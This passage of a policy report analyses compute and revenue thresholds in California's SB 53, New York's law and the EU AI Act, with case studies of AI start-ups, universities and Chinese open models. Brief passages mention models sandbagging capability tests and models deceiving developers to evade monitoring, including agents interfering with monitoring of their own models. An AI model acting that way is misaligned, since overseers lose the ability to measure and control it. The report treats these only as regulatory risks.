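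Neither California nor the EU counts inference, the computing used to run a finished model, toward its threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU Act, Biden's order and the emerging British code of practice, and found that none of them imposes a duty that depends on inference. It is hard to see how a threshold could include it, because the same model would be above the line for a user who runs it with a lot of computing and below it for one who doesn't. The law would then regulate uses of a model rather than the model itself. Ord considers a second, lower line of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but admits it would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

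Ansari would place new duties on the companies that run models. He lists twenty ways to oversee inference and judges that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. For example, the large providers already count the tokens a model uses for reasoning in each request. These tools work on customers who go through a provider, but they give little control over someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on private hardware.

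Inference can also feed back into training. A developer can run a model for a long time to produce excellent solutions, train the next model on them, and repeat. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, and its developers trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. The EU would count the compute used to generate private data this way. California might count it, depending on whether the loop more closely resembles reinforcement learning or data generation.

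The hypothetical developers below show how the counts work out, using the natural reading of California's definition.

| Developer's route to a capable model | California's count | EU's count | Above a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses better algorithms to match, with 8 × 10^24 operations, an older model that took 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | Neither |
| Trains a student with 5 × 10^24, after spending 6 × 10^24 on private answers from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | EU only |
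| Trains the same student on answers that are publicly accessible | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Neither |
| Trains a model with 9 × 10^24 that users run at 1,000 times the usual computing | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Neither |

### Compute as a first filter

The best reply to Hooker is *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank in Oxford. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, since it correlates imperfectly with how well a model predicts text, which correlates imperfectly with ability, which correlates imperfectly with danger. But they think she misunderstands the threshold's purpose. It should only determine which developers must test their models and report to a regulator, and the test results should then determine which safeguards those developers need.

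Mistakes do much less harm when the filter decides only which models get tested. If it picks out a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. If it also decided which models a company could sell, the same mistake would keep a harmless product off the market. Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it should trigger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute threshold should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

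A filter has to work before training, when a developer can estimate compute but has no model to test. Heim and Koessler also agree with SB 53's supporters that a high compute threshold spares small firms, since they estimated the computing cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $70 million in 2024.

They also value compute because outsiders, such as cloud providers, could verify it without seeing a company's secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud providers' billing records could provide a check today, but not on firms that own their chips or spread a training run across several providers.

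Their argument has aged worst on what happens after pre-training. They estimated that later improvements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and did not expect them to let small models skip several generations. They wrote this before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and in Ord's example the gain is about a thousandfold. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so California and the EU were probably wise to count it.

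Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds on different grounds, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. A developer with a huge model can also use better algorithms and heavy inference, so the largest models may well stay ahead. This is a good reason to expect new dangers to appear first in models above the threshold, but it is less reassuring about a small model that acquires the same ability two years later.

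### What a capability trigger would require

A developer can't know whether a capability trigger covers it until someone has tested its model. Requiring every developer to test, including hobbyists who fine-tune open models, would burden thousands of people whose models are plainly harmless. If a legislature instead let developers decide when to test, a developer that never tested would never learn that the law applied to it.

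Someone also has to pay for thorough tests of dangerous abilities, which require time on the model and specialists in fields like virology and computer security. If the developer pays, it can choose cheap tests. A state that pays for them needs access to the model and has to compete with AI companies for staff.

The results of a capability test depend heavily on the tester's effort. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but one who allows ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Better prompts, software tools and a longer time limit would raise the figure further, and Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can change results a great deal. A statute worded only as "capable of carrying out a cyberattack" would leave these choices to the tester.

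Drawing the line by capability has a serious problem when the company running the tests wants a low score. A company that tests to find out whether the law applies has reason to stop early, unlike one that tests for its own safety team. Developers could choose convenient tests or train a model to do badly on them. The model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators would struggle to catch any of this, because a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

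Tests also find only the dangers their designers thought of, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main threshold. It prefers compute because that doesn't require predicting how a model will fail. Even a perfect test would measure only what a model can do, while risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society has prepared.

### How a two-stage rule would work

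A law can use compute to decide who must test and capability to decide who must do more. Heim and Koessler describe the outline. Turned into a statute for safety frameworks, it might run like this:

1. Before a large training run, the developer estimates its compute. If the estimate is above the filter, it notifies the regulator and secures the weights as a precaution.
2. During and after training, the developer tests the model for a short list of dangerous abilities. The regulator sets a minimum number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and an outside evaluator repeats some of the tests.
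3. The regulator compares the results with lines it published beforehand, leaving a margin for later improvements to the model.
4. If the model falls clearly short of every line, the developer files the results and may drop the precautions.
5. If the model reaches a line or comes close, the developer must publish a safety framework and apply the safeguards in it.
6. The developer tests again at regular intervals and after major changes, because new tools can make an old model more capable.

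A developer's revenue would not affect its obligations. A laboratory with no sales would have to test any model above the filter, and would need a safety framework if the tests showed dangerous capabilities. A conglomerate whose large model showed no such capabilities would only have to file its test results.

SB 53 has the two stages in a weaker form. Large frontier developers must set their own capability thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches them. They also design the tests and judge the results, and developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from these requirements. The EU comes closer, since a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can offer benchmark results to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. But the provider has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

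Drafts of SB 1047 also included a version of this idea. An early draft would have had developers decide whether they could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A later draft called the result a "limited duty exemption". Both drafts required developers to make this judgement before training began, so they would have been forecasting the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable, which is why the second stage has to come after there is a model to test.

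The hardest choice is how low to set the filter. Suppose a serious set of tests costs $1 million per model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that adds 1.4% to the computing bill for a model trained with 10^26 operations and 14% at 10^25. At 10^24, the tests would cost more than the training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10^25, so the lower filter would about double the number of results a regulator has to check. That seems manageable for a state that wants to find dangerous models early, and 10^25 looks like a more sensible filter than 10^26 if the only automatic duties are to give notice, protect the weights and run tests.

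A two-stage rule is much better at exempting harmless large models than at finding dangerous small ones, which were the subject of Newsom's veto. Three of the four developers in the table would stay below a filter of 10^25 under either way of counting, so their models would never be tested. A regulator would need a separate power to call in a model on other evidence. The Commission can do this by designating models, but California has no such power. Outsiders can find out what a small model can do if its developer publishes the weights, but not if the developer keeps them private and uses the model only in-house.

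## New entrants and research institutions under the tests

The developers most likely to train a powerful model and keep it in-house are laboratories that have raised a lot of money but have little or nothing to sell, which the press calls neolabs. In October 2026 *The Economist* counted 29 of them, founded over two years, that had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial offering, so at most ten were selling anything. The rest probably had almost no revenue, and a laboratory with almost no revenue could not have met the American states' revenue test, however large a model it trained.

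Other counts differ because "neolab" has no fixed definition. Ámbito's *Neolabs* cites a September survey by the investment fund VC Cafe, in which ten neolabs had raised about $11.6 billion in their latest large rounds. The money is also concentrated, since Safe Superintelligence alone has raised $8 billion, ten times the average of about $800 million for the laboratories in *The Economist*'s count.

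### Six laboratories

Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. It had raised $3 billion by January 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished. In July, Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that the chipmaker Nvidia would invest another $5 billion. SSI has no product, and 余 (2026) writes in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that it plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Its only income may be interest. At 4% a year, $8 billion earns $320 million, so SSI would stay below the $500 million threshold even if a court counted interest as gross revenue.

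Nvidia's own sales would count if it controlled SSI, but that seems unlikely. If SSI was still worth $32 billion just before the investment, as in its last reported valuation, Nvidia would own about 14% of it.

SSI's training compute is unknown. The company says its deal with Nvidia will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SSI hasn't disclosed its starting level, so outsiders can't tell from this whether it has already started a training run above 10^26 operations.

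Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, is easier to classify because it has released models. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. By November 2026 it was preparing to raise another $5 billion at about $40 billion, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, though The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported a sum of at least $1 billion. The company earns money from Tinker, a service for customising models, but its revenue is not public. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that it has about 200 employees, so it would need $2.5 million of revenue per employee to reach $500 million.

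Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. The model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The card does not give the training compute, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, repeats the company's figure of 45 trillion training tokens. Applied to the active parameters, the Commission's formula gives 6 × 4.1 × 10^10 × 4.5 × 10^13, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Using all 975 billion parameters by mistake would give 2.6 × 10^26 and make the company appear to be a frontier developer in California.

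The result is only just above the European threshold, and the formula was meant for simpler models. But Thinking Machines also put Inkling through large-scale reinforcement learning, which would add to the total. It used other companies' open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, to write some of the early training data for that stage, and the Commission counts that computing too if the data is private. Inkling is therefore probably above 10^25 and presumed to carry systemic risk. It is also probably well below 10^26, since the later stages would have needed about eight times as much computing as the first stage to reach that level.

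Thinking Machines Lab clearly counts as a provider in Europe. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which EU law requires, gives July 15, 2026 as the date the company placed Inkling on the EU market. The company also answered no on the form to whether it had signed the Code of Practice, but that question concerns the Code's copyright commitments, so it could still have signed the safety chapter alone. If it has not, and Inkling carries systemic risk, the company has to show by other means that it meets the Article 55 duties.

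Inkling's developer would have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Inkling scored 29.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%, according to Inkling's model card. It is not public whether the company has notified the Commission or argued for an exception.

Thinking Machines Lab's second model, Inkling-Small, is less likely than Inkling to pass the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of July 30. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 140 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, three times Inkling's total.

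Reflection AI, a New York company, raised $2 billion in October 2025, having raised about $130 million before that, according to Observer's *This DeepSeek Rival Founded By DeepMind Alum Raises $2B, Hits $8B Valuation* (2025). A year later it released its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Press accounts of the launch don't give the number of training tokens. If Reflection used as many as Thinking Machines did, training Beam took about 6 × 10^24 operations before reinforcement learning, which is below the European threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations would have required more than 700 trillion tokens.

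That could change with Reflection's next model. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) says the company has billion-dollar computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud provider Nebius.

AMI Labs, the Paris start-up of former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) calls the round Europe's largest seed round. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company could not have revenue in six months. In September a vice president said AMI was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

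AMI builds world models, which predict how a physical situation will develop. LeCun's preferred design predicts an abstract description of what comes next, without producing text or images. Such a model might not meet the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, which is based partly on whether a model can generate language, images or video. In California, coverage would depend on whether the model was general enough to be a foundation model.

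Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion more later in the year, at a valuation of $6 billion according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. It sells nothing and aims to train models with far less data and computing. If it succeeds, it may build a very capable model without coming near a compute threshold. One of its founders has talked about using data a million times more efficiently. Even a hundredfold saving in computing would let a developer match a 10^27-operation model with 10^25 operations.

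Discovery Loop is the newest of the six. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three colleagues, and it closed a $1.2 billion seed round on December 2, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. It aims to automate research, starting with machine learning. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) says the company will be its own first customer and has announced no product or launch date. Its agents have run more than 5,000 automated cycles to improve its models and infrastructure. The EU does not count failed experiments toward its computing threshold, and neither does California on the natural reading of its law, so a company like this could use a great deal of computing without much of it counting.

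Alphabet's revenue put the work of Dean's team under the large-developer rules while they were at Google, but it may not now that they have left. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and the company's cloud partner, but two venture funds led the round. Neither a minority stake nor a cloud contract normally amounts to control. A company without affiliates cannot be a large frontier developer in the year it is founded, because it had no revenue the year before.

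The table gives the most likely position of each laboratory in early December 2026.

| Laboratory | Reported funding | Released model | Training compute, largest model | Revenue in 2025 | Tier under SB 53 | Position under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | None | Unknown | Probably none from sales | Outside the law, or frontier developer if it has started a run above 10^26 | Probably not a provider |
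| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, with more under discussion | Inkling, Inkling-Small | About 1.1 × 10^25 before reinforcement learning (estimate) | Unknown | Probably outside the law | Provider; Inkling probably presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Reflection AI | $2.1 billion | Beam | Unknown | Unknown | Probably outside the law | Provider if it offers Beam in the EU; systemic risk unclear |
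| AMI Labs | $1 billion | None known | Unknown | Probably none | Probably outside the law | Probably not a provider yet |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.2 billion | None known | Unknown | None known | Probably outside the law | Probably not a provider |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | None | Unknown | None; founded in 2026 | Probably outside the law | Probably not a provider |

None of the six appears to owe a safety framework in California. The same will probably be true in New York when its law takes effect in January, unless one of them has earned more than $500 million in 2026. Thinking Machines is the only one that probably has serious risk-management duties anywhere, and it has them because it released a model in Europe.

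### How many large runs the money could buy

Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation run at about $70 million in mid-2024. If computing has become 30% cheaper each year since then, the same run would cost about $29 million in December 2026 (70 × 0.7^2.5). The 30% rate is an assumption, and a chip shortage can raise prices, so the table also shows the 2024 price.

| Laboratory | Runs of 10^26 at $70 million | Runs of 10^26 at $29 million | Size of one run costing a tenth of the funding, at the lower price |
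|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 114 | 276 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 29 | 69 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Reflection AI | 30 | 73 | 7.3 × 10^26 |
| AMI Labs | 15 | 36 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Flapping Airplanes | 17 | 41 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Discovery Loop | 17 | 41 | 4.1 × 10^26 |

The run counts are far too high as a forecast, because no laboratory spends all its money on final training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments. Salaries are another large cost, and the biggest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire AI experts, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article. Laboratories also pay for data and for running their models, and they have already spent some of the money in the table.

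Some of the funding may also be less flexible than cash. Nvidia is both investing in SSI and supplying the chips for its expansion, so much of Nvidia's $5 billion may return to it as payment for hardware. A laboratory with enough money still has to obtain the chips, and finishing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed.

The last column is more useful because a tenth of the funding is a modest share for one important run. On that assumption, all six could pass the American compute threshold. They could still pass it at the 2024 price, though AMI would reach only about 1.5 × 10^26. The conclusion is weaker for a laboratory that rents chips at retail prices. A 10^26 run on H100s at half speed takes about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million at $2 an hour, which is slightly more than a tenth of AMI's funding.

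So a lack of money alone doesn't keep these companies below 10^26 operations, but their research plans might. LeCun thinks that language models are a dead end, Flapping Airplanes wants to use less computing, and Sutskever said in late 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research" after years of scaling. But research plans can change quickly after a promising result. When Nvidia's investment became public, Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up.

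### What an unreleased model would owe

Suppose SSI trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027, uses it only for its own research and sells nothing. It would be a frontier developer under California law, but few of the chapter's clauses would affect it.

Section 22757.12(a), which requires a safety framework, and 22757.12(d), which requires summaries of the risks of internal use, cover only large frontier developers. Section 22757.12(c) requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, so SSI would not have to publish one until it deploys a model. Giving an outsider access to a model would not necessarily count as deployment. SSI gave Nvidia access to research that Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) describes as closely guarded. If that research had included a frontier model, SSI could argue that the access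 was mainly for evaluation, which the definition of deployment excludes.

Section 22757.12(e) would prohibit SSI from making materially false or misleading statements about its model's catastrophic risks or how it manages them, but SSI could comply by saying nothing about either.

Section 22757.13(c) would require it to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The statute recognises only four kinds:

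- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

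The first three kinds of incident all require harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied SSI's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it to the state. Only deception by the model is reportable before anyone is harmed, and the company itself would have to notice it and judge that it had increased the risk. This reliance on the company matters most for a laboratory like Discovery Loop, whose agents work on its own models, because those agents have many chances to interfere with the monitoring.

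Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code would also prevent SSI from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Discovery Loop has 43 people, and a company of that size might have nobody with that job.

If SSI broke the rules on false statements or incident reports, it would face no civil penalty under the chapter. A prosecutor might try California's general unfair competition law, but its penalties for unlawful business practices are capped at $2,500 per violation. The employee's right to sue would probably be a more serious threat.

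New York will add only a shorter deadline for incident reports. In Europe, SSI would probably have no obligations until it placed the model on the market.

### OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2025

Today's leading developers were also once laboratories with little revenue. Applying the tests to their past shows how long the law would have taken to cover them.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would not have qualified as a frontier developer under California's law. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took only about a fifth of the computing needed to meet the law's threshold. OpenAI would also have fallen short of the $500 million revenue threshold, since press reports put its 2022 revenue at about $28 million, less than 6% of that amount. Microsoft was its largest investor by then, but a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, so Microsoft's sales would not have counted. GPT-4 would have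 been well above the EU's compute threshold.

Judging a 2023 model by a 2025 threshold is a little unfair. If California had written its law in early 2023, it might have set the threshold at 10^25 operations. OpenAI would then have been a frontier developer, but at first it would have had to publish only a transparency report for GPT-4, the most capable model in the world at the time. It would probably have had to publish a framework from January 1, 2024, nine months after the model's release, since its revenue was reportedly running at $1.3 billion a year by October 2023.

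Anthropic in January 2025 is a closer case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that revenue grew from about $100 million to about $1 billion over 2024. Those are annualized rates at the start and end of the year, but the test uses total revenue for the year. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month, the total was about $390 million, below the threshold. If it grew by the same dollar amount each month, the total was $550 million, above it. Steady percentage growth is the better guess for a company growing tenfold. Using the December rate instead of the total would have put Anthropic at twice the threshold.

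Anthropic may not have met the compute test either. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was trained with well under 10^26 operations. Claude Opus 4 came out in May, and if Epoch's speculative estimate for it is right, Anthropic became a frontier developer when that model's training run began. So in January 2025 Anthropic was probably outside the law or in its middle tier. A year later its revenue was in the billions of dollars, clearly over the threshold.

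xAI would have come out differently. It released Grok-3, which Epoch puts well above 10^26 operations, in February 2025, when its own revenue was still small. But Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX and the social network X, each with revenue in the billions. Common control makes them affiliates, so xAI would have been a large frontier developer from the start. A founder with another big business gets no grace period, while a founder with the same amount of venture capital does.

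The revenue test would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic within a year or so of their becoming important, because both sold access to their models and passed $500 million in revenue in that time. It works less well for SSI, which has operated for more than two years and does not intend to sell anything before it builds superintelligence.

### Universities, nonprofits and public computers

Universities, by contrast, have plenty of revenue but little computing power. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so California would require it to have a safety framework as soon as one of its departments began training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

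Under New York's academic exemption, a professor at Columbia could train a model without the university having to publish a framework, although Stanford, in California, would have to publish one if it trained the same model. The exemption would probably not cover a partnership in which the university sold access to the model, because selling access goes beyond academic research.

The tests can treat a university and a start-up just as differently. Two of Flapping Airplanes' founders, Ben and Asher Spector, came from doctoral programmes at Stanford. If they had trained a model above 10^26 operations as part of the university's research, Stanford would have needed a framework for it. Their start-up would not need one for the same model, even though it has more than $1 billion from investors.

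SB 53 may not cover public universities. It applies to a "person", and California courts are reluctant to apply a statute's general words to the state's own bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under California's False Claims Act. The University of California could make a similar argument, and SB 53 might then cover Stanford but not Berkeley. No court has considered this question for SB 53.

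SB 53 may also be stricter with nonprofit laboratories than with companies funded by shareholders, because it doesn't define gross revenues. Ordinary accounting rules count donations to a nonprofit as revenue but not money raised from shareholders, and American nonprofits report donations as revenue on their tax returns. If the law follows the accounting, a nonprofit that received a $600 million gift in 2026 and trained a model above 10^26 operations would need a framework in 2027, while SSI, with $8 billion in equity, would not. The legislature probably did not intend that result.

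Few research institutions are close to the compute threshold, though. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, trained its OLMo 2 32B model on about 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations by the Commission's formula. A university cluster with 1,000 H100s running at half speed would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations.

Shared public machines could reach the thresholds much sooner. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the same peak speed as an H100. Running at half its peak speed, the whole machine would pass 10^25 operations in about ten days and 10^26 in a little over three months. No single project is likely to get all of it for that long, but a tenth of the machine for 100 days would be enough to pass the European threshold of 10^25. The AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses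 solely for scientific research. A university that trained such a model on JUPITER and then posted the weights for anyone to use, including companies, could have trouble relying on that exemption.

California's SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant partly for researchers, and asked it to report by January 1, 2027. The cluster still needs funding from the Legislature. If it were ever large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, SB 53 would apply to private universities using it for such a run, but the act doesn't specify whether the developer would be the university, the individual researcher or the consortium.

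## How close firms below the lines come to the leading models

Fast followers release models that outsiders can test. Most of the important fast followers are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights and usually train with far less computing than the American leaders. Their test results help settle how close models below the legal thresholds come to the best ones. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations can nearly match the best, thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations leave out models that matter.

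On public benchmarks, models from firms below the lines have matched leading models about half a year older. They were still clearly behind the best models of the same month, and they do worse on tests that their developers could not see in advance.

### Compute and scores side by side

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The table uses the scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026, except for the score of Kimi K3, a model released later. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that score from early results using Epoch's method, with a 90% confidence interval of 154 to 158 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

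In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an estimate labelled "Confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | ECI | 10^25 line | 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | None found | 155.5 | Probably above | Probably below |
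| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24, within 10 times | 148.2 | Probably below | Below |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 2026 | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24, within 10 times | 144.6 | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24, within 10 times | 146.5 | Probably below | Below |
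| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 2026 | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 2026 | None found | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25, within 30 times | 144.9 | Narrowly above | Probably below |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, within 30 times | 150.0 | Probably above | Narrowly below |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, within 30 times | 147.4 | Above | Probably above |
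| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | None found | 159.4 | Probably above | Unknown |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 less than five months later, with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the estimated compute. The compute gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 would disappear only if Epoch's estimates for both models were wrong by about a factor of ten, in opposite directions.

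The estimates for the Chinese models are better because their developers publish more. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the company's mid-2025 model. With those figures, the European Commission's formula gives 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch's estimate. Even if Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5 were ten times too low, the model would still be below 10^26. But it could be above the European line of 10^25, so the table can't prove that any of these followers stayed below that line.

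The evidence is thinnest for the newest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters, but the model card has no token count. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as Kimi K2, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If it used 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines Lab reported for Inkling, pre-training took 2.8 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would add to either figure, so Kimi K3 is probably above the European line. To pass the American line in pre-training alone, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it used for Kimi K2.

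Efficient training may not keep followers below every computing threshold. Moonshot's strongest model seems to have needed several times as much computing as its predecessor, even though the company claims that design changes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot apparently used the efficiency gain to build a better model, and it may soon pass 10^26 operations if it keeps doing so.

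### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A leading model can also fall below a line. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly better at coding and search than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less computing power in training. Earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern.

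The explanation is how OpenAI divided computing between pre-training and post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. For years, developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques made post-training much more productive, so developers could cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance.

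In Epoch's rough illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and because Anthropic was beating it at coding.

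Epoch's figures for the two models are hard to reconcile. Its mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly below its estimate for GPT-5, but it inferred that number from benchmark scores. In the later article, Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost a little less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. At Grok 4's implied price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, even the $200 million in the illustration would buy 2 × 10^26. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 was above the American line and GPT-5 was below it.

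If California's definitions had been in force that August, OpenAI would have needed a safety framework, because it had once trained a model above 10^26 and had billions in revenue. But GPT-5 would not have counted as a frontier model, so OpenAI could have released it without a transparency report. A competitor that had trained GPT-5 and nothing larger would have been outside the law, however much it earned. GPT-5 would have been well above the threshold for the European presumption.

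GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Epoch notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, a limit of about 6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded most of the best models in that period, while covering a few very large ones that were no better.

Epoch expects the drop in training compute for leading models to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, so post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Further gains would then require more total compute, which is why Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. If Epoch is right, the best models will fall below a fixed compute line for a year or two after each big gain in efficiency, then exceed it again. However, firms behind the leaders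 get the same efficiency gains and start from smaller budgets.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch found the open model with the highest ECI score available by then. It then found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model. Epoch had earlier found a gap of three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

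Epoch's test is generous to open models. It counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leading model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the index. The gap grows to six months if the open model's actual score must be higher. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

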